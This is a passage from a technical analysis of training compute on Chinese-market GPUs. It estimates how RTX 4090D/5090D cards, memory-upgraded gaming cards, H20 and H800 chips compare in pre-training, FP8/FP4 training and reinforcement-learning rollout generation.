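Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University compared a server of eight RTX 4090s with one of eight A800s in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*. Their method, RoundPipe, keeps the whole model in main memory and lets any card process any group of layers. An ordinary pipeline assigns each group to a fixed card, so the other cards have to wait for the one with the most work. In the paper's simulations, this idle time can reach 30% with ordinary schedules, and RoundPipe reduces it to under 4.5%.

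On models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, the 4090 server reached at least 76% of the throughput that the best existing software achieved on the A800s. This seems high for a card with only 53% of an A800's peak, but part of the explanation is that the 4090s ran better software, RoundPipe. On the A800s, RoundPipe was up to 1.47 times as fast as the existing systems. The 235-billion-parameter test was also much lighter than full training because it used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

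RoundPipe needs about 20 bytes of main memory per parameter. A server with 800 GB, like the one in the test, can therefore train all the weights of a model with up to about 40 billion parameters. To train a larger model, a programme has to connect several servers or buy much more main memory.

### Connecting several servers

Data moves more slowly between servers than over PCIe, and Nvidia's software slows it further by routing gaming cards' network traffic through main memory. The Puro-2B team measured an all-reduce across three servers at 8.9 GB/s with the standard software and 19.9 GB/s after modifying it.

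Builders of such clusters have also bought slower networks. DeepSeek's H800 servers each had eight 400-gigabit network connections, one per chip. The Puro-2B servers each had a total of 400 gigabits per second for eight cards, and the 4090 cluster in *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had 100.

Sun and colleagues timed the training of dense Llama models on 64 RTX 4090s in eight servers, combining pipeline and data parallelism. Pipelines are difficult on cards with little memory because the first stage has to hold activations for several pieces of the batch before the backward pass reaches it. Their system, MEPipe, cuts each text into slices and starts the backward pass earlier. Using four slices reduces peak activation memory by more than 70%.

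The paper reports 116 TFLOPS per card for the 13-billion-parameter model, or 35% utilisation based on a peak of 330 TFLOPS. The 4090 reaches that peak only with 16-bit running totals. The researchers kept the totals in 32 bits, where the peak is 165 TFLOPS, so utilisation was about 70%. The 116 TFLOPS figure also counts operations for the whole attention matrix. Counting only six operations per parameter gives about 103 TFLOPS for this model and 93 for the 34-billion-parameter one. On a 4090D, the equivalent figures are about 91 and 82.

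The same models ran on 32 A100s with NVLink and a much faster network. Each 4090 did 47 to 52% as much work as an A100, close to the 53% expected from their peak speeds. So for models of this size, good software removed nearly all of the penalty for slow links. But each test lasted only 100 iterations, too short to show whether training would stay stable for weeks.

#### Adding more cards

The useful batch size is limited, so a larger cluster has to spread the same batch over more cards. Each card then does less work between exchanges, and the pipeline is idle for longer. This matters more for weak cards because a programme needs more of them.

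Sun and colleagues imitated larger clusters by shrinking the batch on their 64 cards. By their formula, the 13-billion-parameter model's pipeline is idle 10% of the time at the batch size representing 512 cards, and 30% at the size representing 2,048. Quadrupling the number of cards would therefore cut each card's throughput by about 23%.

Luo and colleagues saw a similar loss of speed in a real training run, when they pre-trained the 2-billion-parameter Puro-2B on 1.4 trillion tokens with RTX 5090s. The first phase ran on 24 cards at 238 TFLOPS each. When they moved to 96 cards with the same batch size, the speed fell 19%, to 192 TFLOPS per card. They attribute the drop to the growing share of time spent synchronising gradients.

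#### What this implies for the RTX 5090D

The Puro-2B speeds come from a run that did most of its arithmetic in FP8, which made training 1.36 times as fast as BF16 at a similar model size. In BF16, each of the 96 cards would have reached about 141 TFLOPS. A 5090D in the same BF16 run would reach about 100 TFLOPS if Nvidia slowed all number formats equally, or 141 if it didn't slow BF16.

A 5090D is therefore probably somewhat better for training than a 4090D, though a model with 2 billion parameters is an easy test. The Puro-2B team had to place data carefully to fit the training state into 32 GB, so on the 24 GB 5090D V2 it would have had to divide the model differently.

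### Models the size of DeepSeek-V3

No public record shows a developer training a frontier model on gaming cards. The largest multi-server training run described here, Puro-2B, took about 1.7 × 10²² operations, 1/220 of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. Whether 4090Ds could train a model like V3 efficiently therefore has to be estimated by calculation.

V3's H800s each delivered 386 TFLOPS, and communication between servers took about as long as the arithmetic it overlapped with. A server whose eight gaming cards shared one 400-gigabit connection would have an eighth of the network capacity of V3's servers. The same traffic would take eight times as long, which would limit each card to 386 ÷ 8, or about 48 TFLOPS, however fast it could compute. With a 100-gigabit connection, the limit would be 12 TFLOPS.

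Real performance would probably be lower, because gaming cards would also have to use PCIe for transfers within a server, where V3's H800s used NVLink. But a programme could install faster networks or choose a model that sends less data. The 48 TFLOPS limit applies only to V3's design on a network like Puro-2B's.

The table compares these results with an H800 at 40% utilisation for dense models and with V3's measured speed for MoE models. The dense rows use RTX 4090 measurements scaled down to the 4090D.

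| Model and cluster | TFLOPS per 4090D | Share of an H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32 billion parameters, one workstation | 94 | 24% |
| Dense, 13 billion, 64 cards | 91 | 23% |
| Dense, 34 billion, 64 cards | 82 | 21% |
| V3's design, 400 gigabits per server | 48 at most | 12% at most |
| V3's design, 100 gigabits per server | 12 at most | 3% at most |

For dense models of up to about 34 billion parameters, a 4090D trains about as fast as an H20, which runs at 20 to 25% of an H800's speed. This estimate assumes specialised software and a small cluster. For clusters of several hundred cards or more, it should be reduced by about another fifth. For a large MoE model, 10% of an H800's speed is a generous estimate unless there is evidence of a fast network.

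### What the memory rebuilds change

Chinese workshops have doubled the memory of the RTX 4090 and 4090D from 24 to 48 GB, and that of the RTX 4080 and 4080 Super from 16 to 32 GB. They do this by moving the processor to a different circuit board that holds twice as many memory chips.

The processor stays the same, so a 48 GB 4090D has the same peak throughput as a 24 GB one. Memory bandwidth doesn't rise, because the additional chips share the existing connections to the processor. TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM spotted* confirms that the rebuilt 4080 has the same memory bus and number of cores as the original. The PCIe link is also unchanged. Any gain in usable compute therefore has to come from higher utilisation.

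The rebuild can also make a card slimmer. Gaming cards usually have bulky coolers that make it hard to fit eight into a server. According to Tom's Hardware, the 48 GB versions of the 4090 come with a blower, a slimmer cooler designed for machines with several cards.

#### How many cards a large model needs

DeepSeek-V3's main model has 671 billion parameters. (The 685 billion quoted earlier include an extra module that predicts further tokens.) At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state takes 10.7 TB. Dividing this by each card's memory gives the minimum number of cards needed to hold it, with no room for activations.

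| Card | Memory | Cards needed, about |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D | 24 GB | 447 |
| RTX 4080 (rebuilt) or RTX 5090D | 32 GB | 336 |
| RTX 4090D (rebuilt) | 48 GB | 224 |
| H800 | 80 GB | 134 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 112 |

These minimums rarely determine the size of a cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, 15 times as many as it needed to hold the training state, because it needed their computing power. Memory capacity still matters because it determines how many pieces the model must be split into, and each split adds communication between chips or idle time.

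If the 256 experts in a V3 layer occupy 16 servers and the router picks freely, a token's eight experts are on 6.5 different servers on average. With twice the memory per card, the same experts could fit on eight servers, which would lower the average to 5.3 and cut traffic between servers by 19%. In a run limited by the network, throughput could rise by up to 23%.

#### What the extra capacity is worth

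No published training test compares a rebuilt card with the original, but we can roughly estimate the gain from tests on ordinary cards. On a single 24 GB RTX 4090, LLMQ reached 59% utilisation in BF16 with a 14-billion-parameter model and 71% with a 7-billion-parameter one. On a 48 GB card, the larger model would have as much memory per parameter as the smaller one had in that test. If memory explains the whole difference in utilisation, doubling the memory would raise the 14-billion-parameter model's throughput by about 20%.

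With four cards the gain would be much smaller. Utilisation was 67% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 69% for the 7-billion-parameter one, a relative difference of only 3%. Four cards can each hold part of the training state, and good software hides most of the remaining transfers.

Memory was tighter in the MEPipe tests of the 34-billion-parameter model on 64 cards, where parameters, gradients and optimizer data left only about 5 GB per card for activations. These would take up the same space on a 48 GB card, leaving about 29 GB. To fit into 5 GB, a conventional schedule had to recompute activations and split each text between two cards. MEPipe avoided both and was 1.22 times as fast. A team with 48 GB cards could probably get much of that gain without special software.

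An analyst can reasonably assume that a 48 GB 4090D provides 5 to 20% more usable training compute than the ordinary card, with the lower end for teams that already use software like LLMQ or MEPipe. Counting each 48 GB card as two ordinary cards because it has twice the memory would overstate a cluster's training compute by at least two thirds.

Memory-upgraded cards are more useful for running finished models and fine-tuning than for pre-training, because a programme may have only one or two cards for that work and the model has to fit in their memory. TweakTown describes running models as the main use for the 32 GB RTX 4080, so a large market for upgraded cards doesn't show that anyone is using them for pre-training.

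### Prices, rental and volumes

The first upgraded cards of this generation appeared in China in mid-2024. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2X VRAM for AI workloads* found the 48 GB RTX 4090D selling for around $2,500, $685 more than the ordinary version's list price. AutoDL, a Chinese cloud company, rented out both this card and the 32 GB RTX 4080 Super, charging as little as $0.03 an hour for the 4080 Super. A programme can rent such cards instead of buying them, so they may not appear in its inventory.

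Later reports put the price of the 48 GB RTX 4090 at about $3,320 and the 32 GB RTX 4080 at more than 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,480. The materials for the 4090 upgrade cost about $430, so a workshop that already owns a card can convert it cheaply.

Listings for an RTX 5090 with 96 GB, three times its original memory, appeared in September 2026. Dexter (2026), in *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае*, gives a price of about $3,900. The capacity is plausible, since Nvidia sells a 96 GB professional card of the same generation, the RTX PRO 6000. The price is harder to explain because, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*, it is 65% of what the unmodified card costs, and a workshop would have to buy that card before adding memory. Gerke, in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*, also questions the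 price and the specifications. Until someone tests one, an analyst should not assume that the 96 GB version exists in quantity.

Nobody has published a reliable count of rebuilt cards. Niederste-Berg's *Modding der GeForce RTX 4080* describes 32 GB RTX 4080s flooding the Chinese market, and TweakTown considers them an established part of the second-hand trade, but neither gives a number.

The largest estimate concerns the RTX 5090. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarises an October report by Tom's Hardware about a leaked video, in which workshops move the processors and memory of 5090s onto cards with server coolers. Tom's Hardware estimated that the workshops convert thousands of cards a day. At 2,000 a day, that would be 730,000 cards a year, worth about $6 billion at the current price of $8,500 for a new 5090. A single leaked video is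 weak evidence for an industry of that size. Nvidia has also reportedly stopped making the card, so the supply may soon run out. The conversions in the video change the cards' shape and cooling, so they should not count as memory upgrades.

### Reliability

A synchronous training run stops when any card fails, so reliability matters more in a cluster than in a single workstation. Sun and colleagues start from one failure every 12 hours for a thousand A100s and estimate that a thousand RTX 4090s would lose less than 5% of their time to failures. They didn't measure this on a large 4090 cluster. If rebuilt cards failed three times as often, the loss by the same reasoning would be up to 15%.

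There are reasons to expect rebuilt cards to fail more often. They have no manufacturer's warranty, and TweakTown notes that buyers can't know who did the soldering or whether the memory will keep working within its specifications. Some parts are second-hand. The technician whose 48 GB conversion Tom's Hardware describes took the extra memory chips from defective cards, and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China salvaging components from dead boards.

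Memory errors are a less visible risk. Data-centre chips such as the H800 detect and correct flipped bits in their memory. The RTX 4090 has a similar feature, but it is off by default, and turning it on somewhat reduces memory capacity and speed. How well it works on a rebuilt card is unknown. Without error correction, a faulty memory chip could corrupt the training state without stopping the run, and engineers might have to discard days of work once they noticed.

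Some of the cards on sale do not work. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) describes RTX 4090s with a piece of plastic in place of the processor. Buyers would notice quickly, but an estimate based on sales listings would count these cards as working hardware.

### Nvidia's licence terms

Under Nvidia's current driver licence, dated February 2025, software for GeForce cards, the family that includes the RTX 4090D, "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The licence also forbids commercial hosting and bypassing technical limits in the software, and it allows the software only on cards the user owns.

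The data-centre clause dates back to at least January 2018, when *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* (Morris, 2018) reported it. At that time it still had an exception for processing blockchains. Nvidia said it hadn't built the cards for data centres, but DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* notes that many people saw the clause as a way to make customers buy more expensive products.

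The clause has had some effect on the market. The Puro-2B paper by Luo and colleagues cites it as the reason RTX 5090s are not widely available for public rental. But AutoDL still rented out upgraded 4090Ds, and TweakTown mentions Chinese data centres selling off used 4090Ds, so some data centres had evidently installed these cards despite the licence. The licence's ban is therefore not a good reason to exclude gaming cards from an estimate. The terms do make large companies less likely to announce a cluster of gaming cards, and they leave operators without Nvidia's support when something goes wrong.

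## Adjusting for low-precision number formats

Most of the estimates so far compare chips in BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits. Training in 8 or 4 bits can be much faster, but some chips gain more than others, so the speed gap between a downgraded chip and a flagship depends on the format.

These formats divide a number's bits into a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. E4M3, a common kind of FP8, has 4 and 3. FP4 has 2 and 1, so it can represent only eight values, ignoring sign: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

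Halving the number of bits per value can double throughput because circuits that multiply shorter numbers need fewer transistors and less energy, so a chip can hold more of them. The same memory bandwidth also carries twice as many values, which lets memory keep up with the faster arithmetic. An H100 therefore needs a batch of about 300 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy in either FP8 or BF16.

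### What accuracy is at risk

Rounding changes a BF16 number by at most 0.4%, an FP8 number by up to about 6% and an FP4 number by 20% or more. The shorter formats also cover a narrow range. For example, the FP8 format E4M3 has no value above 448, and anything below about 0.001 becomes zero.

Gradients are often too small for low-precision formats to represent, so training software scales each group of numbers before converting it and reverses the scaling afterwards. It usually scales the largest number in the group to the largest number the format can represent, so a single outlier can push ordinary values towards zero. In FP4, any value smaller than a twenty-fourth of the group's largest rounds to zero.

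Many rounding errors in the inputs cancel out, because some numbers round up and others down. Errors in a running total are more serious. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products. If the total had only E4M3's three mantissa bits, the next value after 16 would be 18, so adding 0.5 to 16 would give 16 again, however often the chip repeated it. This is why training software keeps its running totals in 32 bits.

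### DeepSeek-V3's FP8 training

According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was the first open large model to use FP8 for training. DeepSeek ran the matrix multiplications of the linear layers in FP8 on the forward and backward passes. It kept the embedding and output layers, the router that chooses experts, normalisation and attention in 16 or 32 bits because they are sensitive to rounding or take little time.

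**Scaling in small blocks** limits an outlier's effect to its own block. DeepSeek gave a separate scaling factor to every 128 activations of a token and to every 128 × 128 block of weights. Training became unstable when activations were scaled in square blocks like the weights.

The small groups also allowed DeepSeek to use E4M3 throughout. Earlier recipes switched for the backward pass to E5M2, which has a wider range but one fewer mantissa bit. *LLMQ* supports DeepSeek's choice. It reports that pre-training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with E5M2 for the activation gradients gave slightly worse results than with E4M3.

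Accumulation was harder, because Hopper chips such as the H800 don't add up FP8 products in full 32-bit precision. Their matrix units line up 32 products at a time, keep 13 fraction bits and cut off the rest, whereas a 32-bit floating-point number has 23. When DeepSeek multiplied random matrices with 4,096 products in each sum, the error reached nearly 2%.

DeepSeek's workaround keeps the low-precision sums short. After every 128 products, the chip copies the partial total from its matrix units to its general-purpose cores, which apply the scaling factors and add the result to a true 32-bit total. Two groups of threads take turns, so one can multiply while the other adds. Zhao and colleagues still describe the copying overhead as large and ask chip makers to build block scaling into the matrix units, as Nvidia has done in Blackwell.

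FP8 also reduced network traffic. DeepSeek sent activations to the experts in FP8 and returned the results in BF16, so each value took 3 bytes for the round trip instead of 4. Its engineers tested an 8-bit logarithmic format that was more accurate than FP8, but dropped it because Hopper chips converted it too slowly.

To measure the effect on accuracy, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens in both formats. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result. DeepSeek considers this within the normal variation between runs. Training V3 twice was too expensive, so the effect over all 14.8 trillion tokens is unknown.

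### How much of the doubling teams achieve

It is unclear how much FP8 contributed to V3's 386 TFLOPS per chip, because DeepSeek has not published a BF16 run of V3 for comparison. Zhang, Huang and colleagues at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou ran the closest test, reported in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026). They trained a model of V3's size and design on 256 Hopper chips with Nvidia's standard software. FP8 was only 3% faster than BF16, at 1,157 tokens per second per chip compared with 1,122. On a 236-billion-parameter model, FP8 was 5 to 6% slower.

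DeepSeek's own software processed 1,542 tokens per second per chip, 37% more than Zhang and colleagues' BF16 result. FP8 probably explains only part of the difference. DeepSeek also had better communication software and eight times as many chips, which left more memory free on each one.

The gains on gaming cards are larger. LLMQ ran 36 to 59% faster in FP8 than in BF16 on RTX 4090s for models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, and about 20% faster for a model with 0.5 billion. The 36% gain for Puro-2B on RTX 5090s is at the bottom of the range for the larger models.

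Switching from BF16 to FP8 can't fully double training speed because some of the arithmetic stays in 16 bits. By LLMQ's operation counts for a 7-billion-parameter model, this alone limits the gain to about 83%, although the paper puts the limit at 90%. Converting and rearranging numbers also adds work, and FP8 doesn't speed up the parts of a step that involve little arithmetic. Doubling the speed of matrix multiplication makes the whole step at most 1.33 times as fast if multiplication takes half of a BF16 step, and at most 1.54 times as fast if it takes 70%.

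An analyst should multiply a chip's BF16 peak by BF16 utilisation, then increase the result by a realistic gain from FP8. Combining the FP8 peak with BF16 utilisation would assume that FP8 doubles training speed. The gain may be close to zero for an MoE model on H800s with standard software, while 30 to 50% is reasonable for a dense model with well-tuned software. DeepSeek-V3's measured speed already includes any gain from FP8, so estimates based on it need no further adjustment.

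### What the chips support

Nvidia's data-centre chips gained FP8 support with the Hopper generation, according to Nvidia's overview of its matrix units. The Hopper-based H800, H20 and H200 therefore support it, but the older A800 doesn't. None of these four chips can do arithmetic in FP4. Blackwell flagships can, and the B300's peak throughput in FP4 is six times its peak in BF16.

Gaming cards also support FP8, but they run at only half the advertised speed when they keep running totals in 32-bit precision. The table gives peak speeds in TFLOPS from NVIDIA's description of the RTX 5090's design.

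| Format and running total | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, 16-bit total, with sparsity | 1,321 | 1,676 |
| FP8, 16-bit total | 661 | 838 |
| FP8, 32-bit total | 330 | 419 |
| BF16, 32-bit total | 165 | 210 |
| FP4, 32-bit total | none | 1,676 |

When the RTX 4090 came out, NVIDIA advertised 1.3 petaFLOPS for running AI models, which is four times the card's FP8 peak with 32-bit accumulation and eight times its BF16 peak. A 16-bit accumulator has only 10 mantissa bits, fewer than the 13 that caused problems on Hopper, so the FP8 peak with 32-bit accumulation is the right figure for training.

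The launch document also lists 661 TFLOPS for FP8 with 32-bit accumulation, twice the later figure. The later figure is more plausible because it matches the card's slowdown with 32-bit accumulation in 16-bit formats.

The RTX 5090 runs at full speed in FP4 even when it accumulates results in 32 bits, which makes it four times as fast as in FP8. If Nvidia kept that full-speed accumulation in the China-only RTX 5090D, the card's 1,188 TFLOPS in FP4 would be 60% of an H800's FP8 peak. The 5090D's small memory and slow interconnect would still limit what it could train.

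### FP4 training by late 2026

FP4 needs even smaller groups than FP8. In Nvidia's version, NVFP4, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor. In MXFP4, an industry standard, the groups have 32 numbers and the factor must be a power of two.

Nvidia's recipe also uses a random Hadamard transform, which mixes neighbouring values so that no single outlier dominates a group. It applies stochastic rounding to gradients, rounding each value up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that the errors average out.

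*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest NVFP4 pre-training run its developers at Nvidia knew of. They trained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run took twice as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's. Nvidia also used NVFP4 for the 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which it trained on 25 trillion tokens. FP4 pre-training is therefore practical for large models.

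It is less clear how much accuracy FP4 training loses. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several recipes with BF16 over a trillion tokens. Three other 2026 papers report shorter tests: *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, and *Full-Stack FP4*, which also uses FP4 for attention and the optimizer.

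| Test | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, MoE | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, MoE | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion, dense | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87 to 2.88% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% |
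| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | 0.59% |

The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra comes from a different kind of test and may be too low. Nvidia had no complete BF16 run for comparison, so it took copies of the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, continued training each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and measured how much the loss improved. This test would not detect any lasting damage from the earlier FP4 training.

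The small tests are weaker evidence, because Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. When they ran every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in FP4, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then diverged, meaning the loss began to rise. Keeping the last 15% of the layers in BF16 prevented this.

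Nvidia's large models keep the same share of layers in BF16, along with attention and several other parts, which limits the speedup. If 15% of the multiplication stays in BF16, the B300's speed advantage from using FP4 instead of BF16 falls from sixfold to 3.4-fold, before any other losses.

Large runs have also had problems. By the end of Nemotron 3 Super's training, 7% of its parameters had gradients of exactly zero. In a trillion-token test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16. Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged late in training, and resuming in BF16 from the checkpoint at 16 trillion tokens didn't help. FP4 arithmetic was therefore probably not the direct cause, though the training before that checkpoint was in FP4 and may have contributed.

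A loss gap can be roughly converted into extra compute. If doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.5%, in line with early scaling studies, a run with a 0.4% gap needs about 8% more compute to match the loss of a BF16 run, and a run with a 1.2% gap needs about 26% more. An extra 8% is small compared with the gain from faster arithmetic, but an extra 26% could cancel much of that gain. Such gaps may barely affect benchmark scores. *Full-Stack FP4* reports a drop in average accuracy of only 0.1 percentage points.

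### FP4 on chips without FP4 arithmetic

Zhang and colleagues use FP4 on Hopper chips to store and send numbers, but do all matrix multiplication in FP8. On the forward pass, the software converts activations to MXFP4 just before sending them to the experts. It also keeps stored activations in MXFP4 until the backward pass needs them. It converts FP4 directly to FP8, without going through BF16. Gradients are still sent in FP8, because converting them to FP4 would take longer than the smaller transfers would save.

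Each activation takes about 1.03 bytes to send in FP8 and 0.53 in MXFP4, including its share of the scaling factors, so this part of the traffic falls by almost half. On the 671-billion-parameter model, memory use fell from 74.2% to 59.4% of each chip's 80 GB, a saving of about 11.8 GB, or 20% of what the FP8 run used. The paper's figure of a 14.8% reduction in activation memory is actually the drop in percentage points of the whole chip's memory.

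FP4 sped up training only by freeing memory. With otherwise identical settings, the FP4 version processed 1,156 tokens per second per chip and the FP8 version 1,157. Using the freed memory to store activations that the FP8 run had to recompute raised the FP4 version's throughput to 1,302, which was 12.5% more than the best FP8 run that fitted in memory.

The gain depends on memory being scarce. On the 236-billion-parameter model, FP4 storage was 1 to 7% slower than FP8 with the same settings, and the fastest run used BF16. DeepSeek's larger cluster, which had more memory for a model of the same size, did not use FP4 and was 18% faster than the best FP4 result. The H20 has 16 GB more memory than the chips in this test, so it could probably avoid some of the same recomputation without FP4.

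The method can't raise the chip's peak speed, because every number must return to FP8 before the chip can multiply it. It also reduces accuracy slightly. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, its loss was 0.61% higher than with BF16 when they used FP4 storage, and 0.29% higher when they used FP8 alone.

### How the ratios change

The table compares each chip's peak throughput with the B300's. The FP8 figures for gaming cards are for 32-bit accumulation. The last column uses FP4 for the B300 and FP8 for chips without FP4 arithmetic.

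| Chip | Both in BF16 | Both in FP8 | B300 in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 44% | 44% | 15% |
| H20 | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| RTX 4090D | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| RTX 5090D | 7–9% | 7–9% | 9% |

In real training, the ratios also change between BF16 and FP8, because FP8 speeds up arithmetic more than anything else. The H20 benefits most because it spends most of its time on arithmetic. In the earlier step-time example, an H20 ran at 20 to 26% of an H100's speed in BF16. If multiplication were twice as fast on both chips, the H20 would run at 25 to 35%.

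Training in FP8 widens the H800's disadvantage against the H100. In the example layer with eight-way tensor parallelism, the H800's slower links reduced throughput by 19% compared with an H100. If FP8 halves the arithmetic time and the exchanges stay in 16 bits, the loss rises to 29%. The 4090D would fall from 12% to 11% of the H100's speed, even with its PCIe links at full speed. A team that overlaps communication with computation, as DeepSeek did, avoids most of this effect.

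FP4 widens the gap much less than peak speeds suggest. Suppose multiplication takes 50 to 70% of the time in a BF16 training step on a B300, and 15% of that multiplication stays in BF16 when the rest moves to FP4. The B300 would then train 16 to 29% faster than it does in FP8. The H800's speed relative to the B300's would fall by 14 to 22%, not by the two thirds that the table implies.

Because TPP multiplies throughput by bit length, an H800 has the same score in BF16 and FP8, even if its owner gets 50% more training out of it in FP8. The B300 scores 36,000 in FP8 but 54,000 in FP4, because its throughput triples when the bit length halves.

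## Adjusting for reinforcement learning, where the H20 loses less

In pre-training, an H20 does 20 to 25% of an H800's work. It does relatively better in reinforcement learning, because chips spend much of that phase generating rollouts. Generation speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than an H100 or an H800.

### Why memory limits generation

Each step of generation adds one token to every text in progress, so the chip does only about two operations per parameter for each text. It has to read both the parameters and the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for each text's earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them. When the chip generates many texts at once, it can use each read of the parameters for all of them, but it has to read a separate cache for each text.

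Take a dense model with 14 billion parameters in BF16. The parameters take up 28 GB, and the cache of a typical model this size takes about 0.2 MB per token. If a chip is writing 32 texts that are each 4,000 tokens long, the caches add 25.6 GB and each step reads 53.6 GB:

> H20: 53.6 GB ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 13.4 ms
>
> H100: 53.6 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 16.0 ms

The arithmetic takes 6.1 ms on the H20 and 0.9 ms on the H100, and it can overlap with the reading. Memory therefore limits the speed of both chips, and the H20 is 19% faster.

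With 256 texts of 500 tokens each, the caches have the same total size, but each step needs eight times as much arithmetic. The H20 takes 48.4 ms to do that arithmetic. The H100 takes 7.3 ms, but memory still limits its speed, so the full step takes 16.0 ms. At this text length, the H100 becomes faster than the H20 at just over 50 texts.

A long prompt favours the H100 even more, because the chip processes all its tokens together, as in pre-training, and arithmetic sets the pace.

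| Task | H20 | H100 | H20's speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 1 text of 4,000 tokens | 7.2 ms | 8.6 ms | 119% |
| One step, 32 texts of 4,000 tokens | 13.4 ms | 16.0 ms | 119% |
| One step, 256 texts of 500 tokens | 48.4 ms | 16.0 ms | 33% |
| Reading a prompt of 8,000 tokens | 1,510 ms | 230 ms | 15% |

These times assume that both chips reach their rated speeds, which is unrealistic when generating a single text. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 generating one text used only 27% of its rated bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower chip, used 81%. The likely cause is the fixed overhead of starting each operation on the GPU. An H20 would have much the same overhead, so its lead in the first row is probably smaller than 19%.

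MoE models stay limited by memory at larger batches than dense ones. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, analyzes a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 16 H20s. A batch of 64 texts needs about 87% of the experts in each layer, so the chips must read nearly the whole model, even though each token uses only a small part of it. Liu calculates that arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters only when the batch exceeds roughly 225 texts of 8,000 tokens.

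### Is the H20 20% faster at inference?

The best-known claim about the H20 comes from Patel and colleagues, who wrote on 9 November 2023 that it was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Nvidia had samples at the time but had not started mass production. The article's public summary doesn't give the model, batch size or prompt length behind the figure. The figure is close to the 19% difference in memory bandwidth, so it probably describes generation with small batches or long texts. The Institute for Progress also gives the 20% figure, but takes it from the same article.

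Later measurements with large batches show the opposite. On DeepSeek-R1, LMSYS measured 714 output tokens per second on each H20, with 48 texts per chip. The H100 servers in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) produced about 2,790 per chip with a model of the same design, so the H20 ran at 26% of the H100's speed. The H100 test used shorter prompts, which somewhat raised its measured speed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own H800s average 1,850 tokens per second, so the H20 ran at 39% of the H800's speed.

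The gap to newer flagship chips is wider. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 tokens per second per chip on the GB200, using FP4 for the experts, which is 19 times the H20's speed.

Another LMSYS test shows the H20's limit shifting from reading memory to arithmetic as each chip handles more texts at once. Speculative decoding drafts several tokens ahead and checks them all in one step, which takes extra arithmetic but little extra reading. Longer drafts raised throughput from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one text per chip, but lowered it from 675 to 554 with 32 texts per chip, because the H20 had no spare arithmetic capacity left.

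When generating a single text, the H20 comes close to the speed of much stronger chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second on a server of eight H20s and 384 on the B300. The B300's peak throughput in FP4 is 45.6 times the H20's in FP8. These H20s were a later version with 141 GB of memory and about 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, so an analyst should check which version an inventory contains.

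More memory capacity also helps, because it lets a chip write more texts at once. The H200 is an H100 with 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory. In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, the H200 produced 79% more tokens per chip than the H100 when both had to deliver 38 tokens per second to each user. The H20 should get a similar but smaller benefit from its extra 16 GB.

### How much of training goes to rollouts

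Each reinforcement learning step generates answers, called rollouts, scores them, and updates the model's parameters. The model usually generates several answers to each problem so that the update can favour the better ones. The chips that generate rollouts need a copy of the new parameters before they start the next batch.

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for this cycle on 32 H800s training an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software. Generation took 54% of the time, updating the parameters took 23%, and starting the isolated environments in which the model's code runs took 15%.

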